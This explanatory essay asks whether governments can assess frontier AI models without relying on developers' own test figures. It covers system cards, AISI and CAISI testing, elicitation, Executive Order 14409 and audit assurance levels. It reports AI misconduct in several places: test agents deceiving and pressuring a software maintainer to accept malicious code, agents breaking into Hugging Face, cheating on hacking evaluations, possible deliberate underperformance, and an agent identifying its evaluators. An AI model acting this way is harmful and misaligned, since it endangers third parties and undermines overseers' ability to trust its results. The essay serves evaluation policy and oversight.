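# Can governments assess frontier AI without relying on developers' own numbers?

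## What developers' numbers are, and what independence from them would mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train them. Governments want to know what each new model can do because some abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a pathogen, affect national security. Most of what governments know comes from the developers, who test their own models before release and publish the results. A few governments have set up testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but these can test a model before its release only if the developer gives them access.

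Whether a government can do without developers' numbers depends on which number, and which part of producing it, is in question. A published score depends on choices about tasks, tools, time and marking. A government can make some of those choices itself, but for others it needs something from the developer, usually access to the model.

### What a developer publishes

A developer's main publication about a new model is the system card, a technical report released with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is more than 200 pages long and contains four kinds of claims.

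Benchmark scores are the most familiar of developers' numbers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way, which developers use to compare models at work such as coding, mathematics and office tasks. Dangerous-capability tests measure how well models perform harmful tasks. In one of these tests, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a collection of known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, without some of the browser's other defences. The model built a working exploit (a program that uses a flaw to run an attacker's own code) in 245 of 250 attempts. Safeguard tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often filters catch them. Claims about internal use cover how much the developer's staff rely on the model and whether it speeds up their research.

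Anthropic ran most of these evaluations itself. Some outside testing also relied on the company's figures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few tests of its own.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers similar ground, with sections on internal deployment, threat modelling, safeguards and the dangerous capabilities the company tracks. OpenAI also condenses its results into ratings. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). Both GPT-6.2 models got the same rating in November, along with "High" for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High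 AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). These ratings are easy to put in a minister's briefing, but OpenAI defined the categories and assigned the ratings itself.

Internal use is probably the hardest of the four for an outsider to examine, because the evidence is the company's daily work. In the September card, Anthropic concluded, partly from indicators it had redacted from its public risk report, that it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks on the same question with access to internal data, staff surveys and about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The two findings don't strictly conflict, since METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up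 and its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. But an official could not determine from the public versions whether AI had caused a sustained doubling, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Capability and risk

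A capability is something a model can do under favourable conditions, while risk is the prospect of harm, which also depends on who has the model, what safeguards are around it and what defences those people would face.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, so their underlying capability is the same. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Mythos with the safeguards off. In Fable, the version on general release, filters catch hacking requests and on most interfaces pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so ordinary customers get almost exactly the older model's performance on hacking tasks. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next pair, launched in November with its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

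Risk can also change when capability barely does. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, tested OpenAI's model in the weeks before its launch. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes no distinct increase in biological ability, but it does describe a weaker safeguard. With OpenAI's outer filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to stop dangerous DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused all along, so the gap would have mattered only if the outer filters failed.

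To judge the risk a capability poses, a tester needs to work out who would use the model, what they would do with it, and what obstacles they would face. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls this risk modelling and notes that it often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors. Intelligence services hold such information, which developers mostly lack. So even a government that depends on a developer for the capability figure may be better placed than the developer to judge what the figure means for public safety.

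### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to perform them. If the model succeeds, they take some action, such as holding back the release. Dividing this procedure into smaller steps helps show who depends on whom.

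The tester first chooses the tasks. Testers can't ask a model to attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks. A proxy gives reassurance only if a model that fails it would also fail at the real thing. For hacking, AISI often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a string of text on a target computer. AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one is poor evidence about the rest. A state can do all of this without a developer's permission, and its knowledge of real attackers may help it do so better.

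A government then has to obtain the model, and the developer controls nearly everything it needs for testing. AISI asked for a version without trained-in refusals, the ability to turn safeguards on and off and to train the model further, and conversations with the company's own testers. Outsiders often get less. Their access can range from the model's outputs alone to its weights and internal workings, and their time is short as well. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

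Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, time and computing power, and it can shift a result without any change to the model. ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, consists of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, with 16 markers of progress for each attempt. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 markers when Anthropic let it work uninterrupted until it stopped on its own. When the software told it to keep trying each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61, a gain of about 7%.

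Poor elicitation produces false negatives, in which the tester concludes that a model cannot do something it can. Barnett and Thiergart regard adequate elicitation as an assumption that developers should have to justify, and they doubt that anyone can yet justify it for models acting on their own, which might underperform on purpose. Testers can also overestimate a model by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they later score, which is why AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for practice and testing. A state can hire people to do elicitation, but the developer's staff will usually have worked with the model for longer, and AISI wanted their advice.

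Scoring is easy when the task is to find a flag, because a machine can check for it. Open-ended answers need human experts, or another AI model that marks against the experts' written criteria. Both kinds of marking can be unreliable. Three chemistry experts rated how much help Mythos 5.1 gave with a catastrophic scenario. Two put it on a level with a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. In another of Anthropic's hacking tests, the same model that wrote an exploit also judged whether it had used the intended flaw. A state tester with its own markers could replace that judge fairly cheaply.

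Somebody then has to interpret the score. Judging whether 12.61 markers out of 16 is dangerous requires a comparison, with human experts or with earlier models, and a threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, thinks Anthropic's threshold decisions come down to "vibes". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agrees with most of the decisions but complains that the company does not specify what higher number would have changed them. Stronger evidence that interpretation is a separate step comes from METR, which had seen non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. AISI's stated goal was to define in advance which results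 would count as crossing a threshold, and governments can do that without anyone's permission.

The last step is publication. A government can publish its own findings, subject to whatever it promised in return for access, but in practice many outside results reach the public through the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes, under separate headings, AISI's and Apollo Research's alignment tests, which concern how the model tends to behave. Anthropic reported AISI's hacking tests of Claude Opus 5 alongside five of its own.

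### A scale of dependence

The more of these steps the state performs itself, the more independent its assessment is. Six ways of producing a figure cover most of the range of independence.

| Way of getting a figure | What the state does | What the developer still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the reported figure | Reads it | Everything |
| Have the figure audited | Sends outsiders to check it against the developer's records, systems and practices | The model, the tasks, the original test and the records |
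| Repeat the developer's test | Runs the same tasks again | The model and the tasks |
| Run its own test on a supplied model | Chooses tasks, elicits, scores, interprets | The model, and the time allowed with it |
| Test a public or open-weight model | Everything, after release | The product as sold, or weights that anyone can download |
| Estimate from indirect evidence | Infers ability from earlier models, computing power, incidents | Nothing directly |

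A hypothetical example shows how the figure changes. Suppose a developer called Larch announces that its new model solved 62 of 100 hacking tasks.

If a government accepts Larch's figure, its officials write "62%" in a briefing. This takes no effort, and the figure may be right, but the officials do not know how long the model had for each task, whether its safeguards were on, or whether Larch ran the test five times and reported the best result.

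Auditors with access to Larch's logs find that in four of the 62 successes the model had come across a file containing the answers, so they correct the score to 58. They also learn that Larch cut off every attempt after one hour, but they can't tell from the logs what the model would have done with six. Real auditors may accept a developer's numbers but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

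Next, a state agency repeats Larch's test with the answer file removed and gets 55. On 100 tasks, a score in this range has a standard error of up to about five points from chance alone, so 55 is no reason to doubt 58. But all of Larch's tasks concern websites, so if the model is much better at breaking into corporate networks, the agency has missed that too.

So the agency writes 40 network tasks of its own, keeps them secret, gets access to the model with its safeguards off and allows six hours for each task. The model solves 31. That score can't be compared with 62 of 100 because the tests are different, so the agency has to run older models on the same tasks to learn whether 31 is high. In a real case, GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its tests on AISI's hardest simulated corporate network, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model used as a control, completed none, according to EconoTimes'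 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Larch still decides which version of its model to provide and when. With GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio got access on October 26, received changed versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public launch.

If Larch refuses to lend the model, the agency can wait for the release and open an ordinary account. Through it, the model solves only 8 of the 40, because Larch's filters block most of the attempts. That score is a fair measure of what a customer can get without special tricks, but not of the model's ability. Charnock and colleagues warn of this problem, and add that limits on the number of requests may leave a tester with too few runs for sound statistics. If Larch had published the weights, the agency could have trained the model not to refuse, taken as long as it liked and scored perhaps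 30, though by then anyone else could have done the same.

Finally, suppose Larch keeps its next model for internal use, so the agency has nothing to test. The agency can extrapolate from the scores of older models and from the computing power Larch seems to have used in training. AISI has used computing power as a proxy to choose which models to test, while admitting that it could miss some. With only this evidence, the agency could give only a range, something like "between 25 and 38 of 40".

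More independent estimates on this scale are not always more accurate. The estimate that depends least on Larch is also the vaguest, and the figure a minister would most want, 31 of 40, required Larch's cooperation. Almost all of the remaining dependence at that point exists because Larch has the model and the agency does not.

### Why compare this with GDP?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians calculate it from the national accounts, which are tables of what each part of the economy produces, earns and spends. They can't observe GDP directly, so they assemble it from surveys, tax records and many assumptions, including weights from a detailed survey of one past year, the base year.

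The comparison with GDP is useful because people who rely on GDP figures are in much the same position as a government reading a system card. Lenders, investors and aid agencies need the figure, but few of them could produce it. The office that produces it has too few staff, uses old surveys, and reports to a government that may prefer a particular result. African countries have decades of experience with large revisions, national accounts made by foreigners, and attempts to build offices that can do the work alone. The main weakness of the comparison is that a developer owns the model it reports on and can withhold it or change it overnight, whereas a statistical office cannot stop a bank from counting lorries at the border or a trading partner from publishing its own customs data. This makes outside checking easier for GDP than for frontier AI. In another respect it is harder for GDP, because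 a developer can give outsiders a copy of its model to run again under different conditions, and no country can do that with its economy.

### Three views

Some people argue that governments should test the models themselves. They want public bodies to have their own test tasks, staff and secret knowledge of threats, and they accept that developers will have to hand over the models.

Others think governments should have developers' reports audited. On this view, companies hold the best evidence in their logs, their unreleased models and what their staff know, so a state gains more by having qualified outsiders check that evidence than by producing its own, more limited figures.

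A third group wants outsiders to measure the models without developers' help, using released products, open weights and indirect evidence. It accepts later and rougher figures because developers cannot withhold, delay or redact them.

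## The case for governments testing models themselves

The British government founded AISI, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, arguing that it knew too little about a technology it might have to regulate. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* states that governments can make effective AI policy only "if they understand the technology better than they do today". At the Bletchley Park summit that month, AI companies agreed that governments should test models before release, and by February 2024 AISI had begun to do so.

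The argument now also has a diplomatic side. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, says that governments don't want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. On this view, a British minister who wants to know whether a Californian company's model could break into hospital computer systems in Britain should ask the government's own staff.

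### What a state can add

The best argument for government testing is that intelligence services have secret information about attackers that developers mostly lack. AISI claims that state-backed evaluators have "unique capability and expertise" to build national-security information into their tests.

AISI's original question about misuse was whether a model meaningfully lowers the barriers for people who want to cause large-scale harm by hacking or by using chemical or biological agents. To answer it, a tester has to know what the barriers are now. Suppose an intelligence service has learned that a hostile group has nearly everything it needs to attack a water system but keeps failing at one step. A tester who knows this can check whether a new model would get the group past that step. The developer's staff would have to guess, and they might spend most of their effort on steps the group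 has already mastered.

AISI gets such knowledge from elsewhere in government. Its research agenda lists the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the wider national security community among its partners. In the US, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from several agencies. Evaluators from across government can join CAISI's tests and regularly comment on them through the taskforce, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

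A government can also run the same tests on different companies' models. AISI spent thousands of hours building its own tests for hacking, chemical and biological misuse, models acting on their own, safeguards and effects on society. Developers compare their models with rivals', but they can usually test only the versions on sale, with the filters on. A government that has agreements with several companies can test all their models under the same conditions, including unreleased ones. This advantage gets less attention than secret knowledge, but it may matter more from day to day, because officials mostly want to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one and whether another company has one like it.

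Finally, a government can act on what it finds by warning hospitals and power companies, changing the law, or having its own experts fix the weaknesses that a model exposes. The testers themselves, however, have little power. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any attempt to impose requirements on developers, and one purpose of CAISI's agreements is to bring about "voluntary product improvements". Either body can raise a worrying result with the developer and brief ministers or officials, but anything firmer depends on other parts of government.

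### How AISI and CAISI test a model

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. It announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The administration had earlier scrapped security reviews of AI because it considered them too burdensome, and Cybersecurity Dive attributed its change of mind to Anthropic's announcement that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly.

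AISI has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it announced one with Microsoft on the day of CAISI's announcement. Such arrangements don't fully protect a foreign tester's access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House at one point blocked British officials from testing advanced American models, but had reversed that decision by October.

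NIST says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total seems to include tests after release as well as before, and NIST named none of the models, so an outsider can't tell from the count how many models CAISI examined early enough to influence a launch.

The institutes then have to choose what to test. AISI has concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* commits it to testing before and after deployment.

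Testers then need a version of the model whose safeguards won't block their tests. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and AISI can switch off the filters that companies use to block hacking requests. AISI studies the safeguards separately. In February 2026 it published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's defences for many harmful requests. The technique worked even against the best-defended systems.

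Where a model is tested matters because the test questions can themselves be secret. If an official types a classified detail into a model running on the developer's computers, the developer could in principle read it. Testing inside a secure government facility would avoid this problem. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI would test the three companies' models in classified environments. NIST itself says only that the agreements "support" classified testing, and does not promise that every model will go through it.

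AISI runs its tests with its own software, Inspect, which it released as open source in April 2024. Testers can use Inspect to write prompts, give a model tools, hold a conversation over many turns and have another model mark the answers. Much of the software AISI has built since then is for testing agents, which are models that work on their own over many steps. Some of these tools run agents in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and others search the transcripts of what the agents did. Another program, optstop, stops a test once the estimate of its result is precise or stable enough.

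Anyone can download these programs, so another institute or a developer could repeat one of AISI's tests if AISI shared the tasks. AISI has published dozens of ready-made evaluations, but it has good reason to withhold others, because developers can train their models on any task they have seen.

The two bodies differ most in what they publish. AISI posts short accounts of many of its tests and names the models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of results. CAISI has published some results jointly with AISI, starting with evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. But CAISI's standards for testing models were still unclear when it announced the May agreements, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

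### What government tests have found

The results AISI published in 2026 were largely about hacking. Its harder tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to resemble real ones. An agent gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and has to work out the whole attack itself. Capture-the-flag exercises usually test one skill at a time, but on a range, an agent that is good at every separate step can still fail because it loses track of what it has already done.

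Claude Mythos Preview was the first big occasion for a quick government test. Anthropic announced in April that it wouldn't release the model publicly, citing the model's ability to find serious flaws in software. AISI was the only government body outside the US with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI found continued improvement over earlier models on capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations.

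AISI's simulations tested whether the model could complete an attack, whereas Anthropic had warned about its ability to find flaws, so these findings don't strictly confirm Anthropic's result. They do support the general alarm, and they suggest that the biggest change was in long attacks. CEPA described the British test as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, but a simulation can't establish that, since real networks have staff who may notice an intruder.

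A few weeks later, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It was one of the strongest models AISI had tried on its hacking tasks and the second to complete one of the attack simulations from start to finish. Because AISI had run both companies' models on its own tasks, it could tell ministers that advanced hacking ability was not limited to Anthropic's model. Neither company was well placed to show this alone. The finding matters for policy because restricting one company's model does little good if a competitor is about to sell a similar one.

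By the end of the year, AISI's tests had become too easy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on the hardest range, which agreed with OpenAI's own "Critical" rating. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that GPT-6 also beat that range. Twelve attempts is still a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of only 78% would succeed in all of them about one time in 20. The bigger limitation is that a perfect score gives only a minimum for a model's ability. If the next model also completes every run, AISI won't be able to tell from this range whether it is slightly better or far better.

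AISI's research gives further reasons to be cautious about any single score, including AISI's own. Testers usually cap the computing power an agent can use on a task. When AISI raised the caps, agents solved harder tasks, and the estimated speed of progress also changed. A government that sets a lower cap than the developer will probably get a lower score, and the developer's number may then be closer to what a well-funded attacker could achieve. AISI also found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so a tester who looks only at the final score may credit a model with a skill it didn't use. Testers who are independent of the developer still face both problems. To deal with them, a government has to pay for more computing power and for people or software to read the transcripts.

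### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to build a framework for measuring how well advanced AI models can hack. The framework is voluntary for developers, and officials had finished it on schedule by early August, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

The order gives the work to a small group of national security officials, who build a classified set of tests. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term that the order does not publicly define. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, sets the standard and has the final say on whether a model meets it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government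 then asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure that get the model early.

Suppose Larch, the invented developer from the earlier example, plans to give a covered model to its trusted partners on 31 March. The government could ask for the model from 1 March, 30 days before the partners get it, and the public might not get it until May. Thirty days would be generous compared with the less than a week AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it is the maximum, and the government could get much less.

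The government asks for a model because the model has reached the threshold, so it needs some evidence of the model's ability before the 30 days begin. If the model is unreleased, that evidence must come from the developer's own results or from an earlier test that the developer allowed. Even a classified government assessment may therefore start from a developer's number.

The framework also covers only hacking. Governments' secret knowledge is at least as strong a reason for them to test models for biological and chemical weapons risks, but in those areas the order adds nothing to what CAISI can arrange through its agreements.

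Mingyan Liu, who wrote the federation's analysis, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. If the NSA chose tests that predicted real attacks poorly, dangerous models might fall below the threshold, or harmless ones might go through weeks of unnecessary checks, and the public record would look the same in both cases. Liu also objects that the order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether a given company deserves early access.

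The secrecy is reasonable to defend, because if the NSA published the threshold, developers would know what score to stay under and foreign governments would learn which attacks worry the US. Much of the value of a state test comes from questions that nobody outside has seen. But under this framework the public would have to accept the NSA's decisions without verification, which is the same problem it has with developers' numbers.

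Liu proposes using assessors who can see the secrets but don't work for the NSA. The Department of Defense would designate some federally funded research and development centres, which are research organisations that work under long-term government contracts. Liu's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services. NIST would separately publish the criteria for trusted partners.

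An extra assessor would add time and cost, but Liu thinks this is manageable because the centres already have the contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The proposal would probably help with honest mistakes, since a second group of experts could notice a badly designed test. It would help less if the NSA had a reason to prefer a particular answer, because the NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors and already funds the centres. Liu counts the centres' relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but they could also make the centres reluctant to contradict the NSA.

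### The hazards of testing

A tester who switches off a model's safeguards creates a risk that the public version doesn't pose. In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two. The 122 runs were done with the developers' hacking filters off and with internet access, so that the agents would have what a human attacker has. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

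AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs, so the other nine runs with such actions must have been Mythos 5's, about a fifth of its 43. The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs. These figures aren't reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort.

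Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to solve the range, and in some runs a mistake in AISI's prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. Some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI was also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and how far they took the situation to be a fictional test.

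AISI admitted several failings of its own. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It also had no system for monitoring these runs in real time. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual traffic only on the morning of the 28th. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour.

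AISI had already reported in April that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures. AISI had also built a benchmark for whether agents can break out of sandboxes. The July test came with an internet connection, so no agent needed to break out.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, then resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October after making three changes with support from the NCSC, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which could previously be the default. New monitoring can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. AISI also now designs evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and checks that each task can be solved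 by the intended route. However, restricting an agent's internet access makes it a less realistic stand-in for a human attacker.

The pause lasted about two months and included September, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. AISI kept testing the model in other ways. It reported on 28 September that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains, the kind of attack at the centre of the July incident, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But a government that relies on one testing body loses some of its own evidence whenever that body has to pause testing.

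The AISI incident is a weak argument for leaving tests to companies, because private testers had similar trouble. CyberScoop reported that another incident occurred on 29 July, a day after AISI's alarm, in a hacking evaluation of OpenAI's models that involved the security firm Irregular. AISI has said it intends to have METR independently review its own incident.

OpenAI responded by reviewing how it lets outsiders test its models. Among other things, it will assess outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions under which a test should stop. This is a sensible precaution after an agent targeted real people, but it gives OpenAI a say in test conditions that AISI previously chose itself.

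## The case for auditing what developers report

A government that tests a model itself learns little about anything else. Supporters of auditing think the few available experts would learn more inside the company, where most of the evidence is.

An auditor who can read the logs of Larch, a hypothetical developer, and interview its staff may find out which results Larch left out of its report and what its engineers worry about. A state agency can't learn either by running 40 secret hacking tasks.

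Many of the risks also come from how a company works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways a sound test of one system can mislead people about the company that built it. The tester may examine Larch's public model while a more dangerous one runs inside the company with wider permissions. Larch may loosen a filter or add a tool a week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm once Larch builds it into an agent that works in many small steps. And Larch may protect its public product well but store the weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without filters.

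In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mostly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A government that tested only models intended for release would have missed it.

Brundage and colleagues also doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, or keep up with the companies. They estimate that only a few hundred people in the world work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, at nonprofits and government institutes combined. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, but CAISI has far less. Private auditors would have to recruit from the same few hundred people, which weakens this argument for auditing. Brundage and colleagues also prefer private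 auditors because they don't want one institution to control all oversight of AI. They would still have governments set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones, much as governments do with financial auditing.

### What auditors would examine

The proposal has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Some work for organisations that could do the audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions.

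Auditors would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

Auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Records of computing power can reveal a training run that the company did not disclose. If Larch's chips did far more work than its declared models required, an auditor would ask what the extra work was for. Minutes, release checklists and interviews show who approved a launch and whether staff followed the company's rules when a deadline was close.

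How much anyone can trust an audit's result depends on what the auditors saw, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels depend partly on the kind of access auditors have. With black-box access, an auditor sees only a model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access includes the weights and internal workings.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors get | What they could still miss |
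|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | Abilities that only skilled elicitation reveals; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of computing power and decisions; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
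| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering; checks on the hardware itself; unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

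Suppose Larch ran its hacking test five times and published only the best score. At AAL-1, the auditor would ask Larch whether it had reported every run and would mostly have to accept the answer. METR did something similar in 2025. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident in its own tests of GPT-5, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun some of Larch's tests, compare the results with the logs and probably notice the four unreported runs. The auditor would also check that the model being tested was the one customers were using.

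An AAL-2 audit still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 drop that assumption. The paper proposing these levels borrows AAL-4 from arms control and suggests that it might one day help verify a US-China agreement. In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-year. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if heavy investment began soon. It recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's pace of progress resembles AAL-2 in its length, its interviews and its use of internal data, though it addressed a single question.

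For now, a government that relies on audits has to assume that developers make mistakes and cut corners but don't commit elaborate fraud. That may well be true of today's companies, but it is the assumption a sceptical minister would most want tested.

Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. The proposal would have auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. Software can also let an auditor run secret questions on a secret model without either party seeing the other's material. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safeguards, and would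 lapse if any of them changed.

### What developers have in mind

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) five months before the auditing proposal. It describes three ways outsiders can help assess a model. They can confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning. They can test the model with their own methods, including attempts to break its safeguards. They can also provide expertise the company lacks, for instance in biosecurity.

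According to the Forum, outsiders who rerun a test sometimes find errors in the original or that a small change in a prompt changes the result. Reviewers of a safety argument may find that the company treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum also admits that documents describe what a company intended to build, so a reviewer who only reads them learns little about how the safeguards perform under stress.

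The two accounts differ mainly on who controls the assessment. The Forum would have developers bring in outsiders when, and as deeply as, the developers judge most useful, and give them "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen an inquiry when they find something odd. The Forum would also let a company's own employees do some of the open-ended assessments if they were independent enough of the teams that did the original work, whereas Brundage and colleagues don't count internal auditors as independent. The Forum's report leaves out broader auditing and compliance with regulation, so it shouldn't be read as the industry's full answer to the proposal.

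The minimum-information rule makes sense for model weights or details of how to make a pathogen, but it works badly for records, because an auditor often can't tell what is necessary until they have seen more than the minimum.

### What the law requires

European rules come closest to requiring an audit. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to independent external evaluations, including after a model has gone on sale, as long as they can find qualified evaluators. That exception could matter a good deal in a field of a few hundred people. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign and comply are presumed to conform to the EU's AI Act, according to Brundage and colleagues. When they wrote, many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The European Commission can also demand access to a model under its own powers.

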